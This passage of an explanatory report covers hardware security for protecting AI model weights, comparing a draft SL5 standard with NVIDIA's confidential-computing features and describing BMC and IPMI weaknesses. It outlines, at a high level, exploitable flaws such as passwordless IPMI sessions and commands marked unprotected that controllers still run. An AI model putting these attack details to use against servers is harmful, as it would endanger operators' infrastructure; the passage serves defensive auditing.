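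- Each accelerator has an identity key from the factory, in storage that the host cannot read.
- Accelerators authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the host.
- Each accelerator signs its boot measurements with a protected key, so that a remote party can check them.
- The accelerator controls access to its own memory and runs only authorised, signed code.
- Chip makers protect against tampering during design, manufacture and integration, and operators inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards.

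Buyers also have to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. They try to read protected memory from the host, check the signed measurements and confirm that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would have exposed Supermicro's fault much sooner than reading a data sheet that lists a "root of trust".

The mutual authentication requirement addresses a weakness that Moore describes inside ordinary servers. A BMC exchanges management messages with network cards, power supplies and GPUs over a shared connection, and he says it accepts any device attached to that connection. SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's GPUs use for attestation, could authenticate these parts, but only if the server maker uses it for them.

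Thiergart and colleagues present SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029 and do not say that any company has reached it. They report that today's commercial accelerators still have gaps, so a company relying on those chips could not credibly claim to meet the draft in full. Outsiders may find any later claims hard to judge, because the draft makes the company's own chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority for its secure buildings.

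The draft also bans connections between the SL5 network and outside networks, and requires incoming data to be held in a separate area for screening. Notices of revoked certificates would presumably be held there too, adding to the usual delays at an air-gapped site.

### How NVIDIA's system compares

| SL5 requirement | NVIDIA's current position |
|---|---|
| Identity from the factory | GPUs have certified device identities |
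| Signed boot measurements | GPU attestation reports provide them |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Blackwell encrypts NVLink, Hopper does not |
| Memory protection controlled by the accelerator | Blackwell relies on the CPU's trusted execution environment |
| Code checks controlled by the accelerator | Blackwell relies on the CPU here too |
| Protection against physical attack | NVIDIA's threat model excludes it |

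Thiergart and colleagues reported the Blackwell gaps in the table. The gaps are serious because the TEE.fail team has forged evidence from a CPU, and such forgeries could undermine the GPU's protection as well. Operators can't close the gaps by changing a setting, because engineers have to design the missing features into a chip before manufacture. The draft therefore tells buyers to raise these features with chip makers while a new chip is still being designed.

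*Limitations and Open Questions*, a one-paragraph page in NVIDIA's guide to running proprietary models on customers' servers, is mostly about compatibility. It mentions restrictions on the software that runs containers and on how operators configure their machines, and refers readers to a separate list.

According to an operations guide from NVIDIA (2025), support for confidential modes depends on the exact combination of hardware, driver and firmware. In the modes the guide covers, operators can't divide one GPU into several isolated parts or let network cards exchange data directly with GPU memory. Some profiling tools don't work, and NVIDIA advises against relying on one of its standard timing functions.

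Confidential mode also makes everyday operation harder. If the driver shuts down while a GPU is idle, it destroys the encryption keys it shares with that GPU, and the GPU must be reset before the two can establish new ones, so operators have to keep the driver loaded. A hospital running one model can tolerate these restrictions, but a cloud company that rents out fractions of GPUs could reasonably leave confidential mode off.

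### How many deployments use the checks

The surveys of management controllers did not measure how far AI operators use attestation, which would require knowing the share of deployments that verify it, the share that refuse machines that fail it, and the share that have rehearsed revoking a key. NVIDIA publishes acceptance tests for its architecture, including tests with altered launch settings, expired evidence and an unavailable key service, but does not say how many customers have run them.

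NVIDIA has named a few companies that use its hardware to protect models on customers' premises, so some deployments exist. Estimating the percentage of companies that use these protections would also require knowing how many run models without them. NVIDIA's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs under its Fleet Intelligence software can't be used for this estimate, because that software monitors GPUs and doesn't control access to model keys.

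The surveys of BMCs weakly suggest that some operators who could enforce attestation don't. Hundreds of controllers still have a factory password that their owners could change in minutes, and attestation takes more work and can stop a service when it goes wrong. But companies that run expensive AI servers may take more care than the owners of old HPE machines, and the surveys don't show how many operators leave attestation unenforced.

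### Missing, switched off, or ignored

A server can be unprotected because nobody built the protection, nobody turned it on, or nothing happens when it reports a problem. These failures look alike from the outside, but different people have to fix them.

Makers and standards bodies have to fix gaps in the technology, such as Blackwell's reliance on the CPU and the IPMI login that gives out a password-derived code. Operators can only work around these faults. Moore recommends disabling IPMI where possible, using the newer Redfish interface, and putting BMCs on separate networks. Redfish also has flaws, including one that attackers can exploit without logging in, so separate networks are still worth having.

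When a protection exists but is off, the operator can usually fix it. For example, one IPMI option lets a client complete a session without a password. Owners can disable this option, but Moore found 697 public controllers that allowed it 13 years after Farmer publicised it. Turning a protection on may have drawbacks, as with NVIDIA's confidential modes, so operators can leave it off deliberately or by oversight.

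Unenforced checks are the hardest flaws to notice, because every component appears to be working. In three vendors' IPMI software, the two sides agree to authenticate and encrypt their messages, but the sender also marks each message as protected or unprotected. Moore found that an attacker who knew the number of a live session could mark a command as unprotected, and the controller would run it despite the agreement.

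AI servers can have the same problem at a higher level, for example if a key broker reads only the GPU result in a verdict like Intel's sample and ignores the warning about the processor.

Operators can find checks whose results are being ignored by submitting a machine that should fail them. NVIDIA's tests include starting a server with an unapproved image or with a GPU outside confidential mode. In either case, the machine should not receive the key. If it does, the key-release policy needs to change, and newer hardware would not help.
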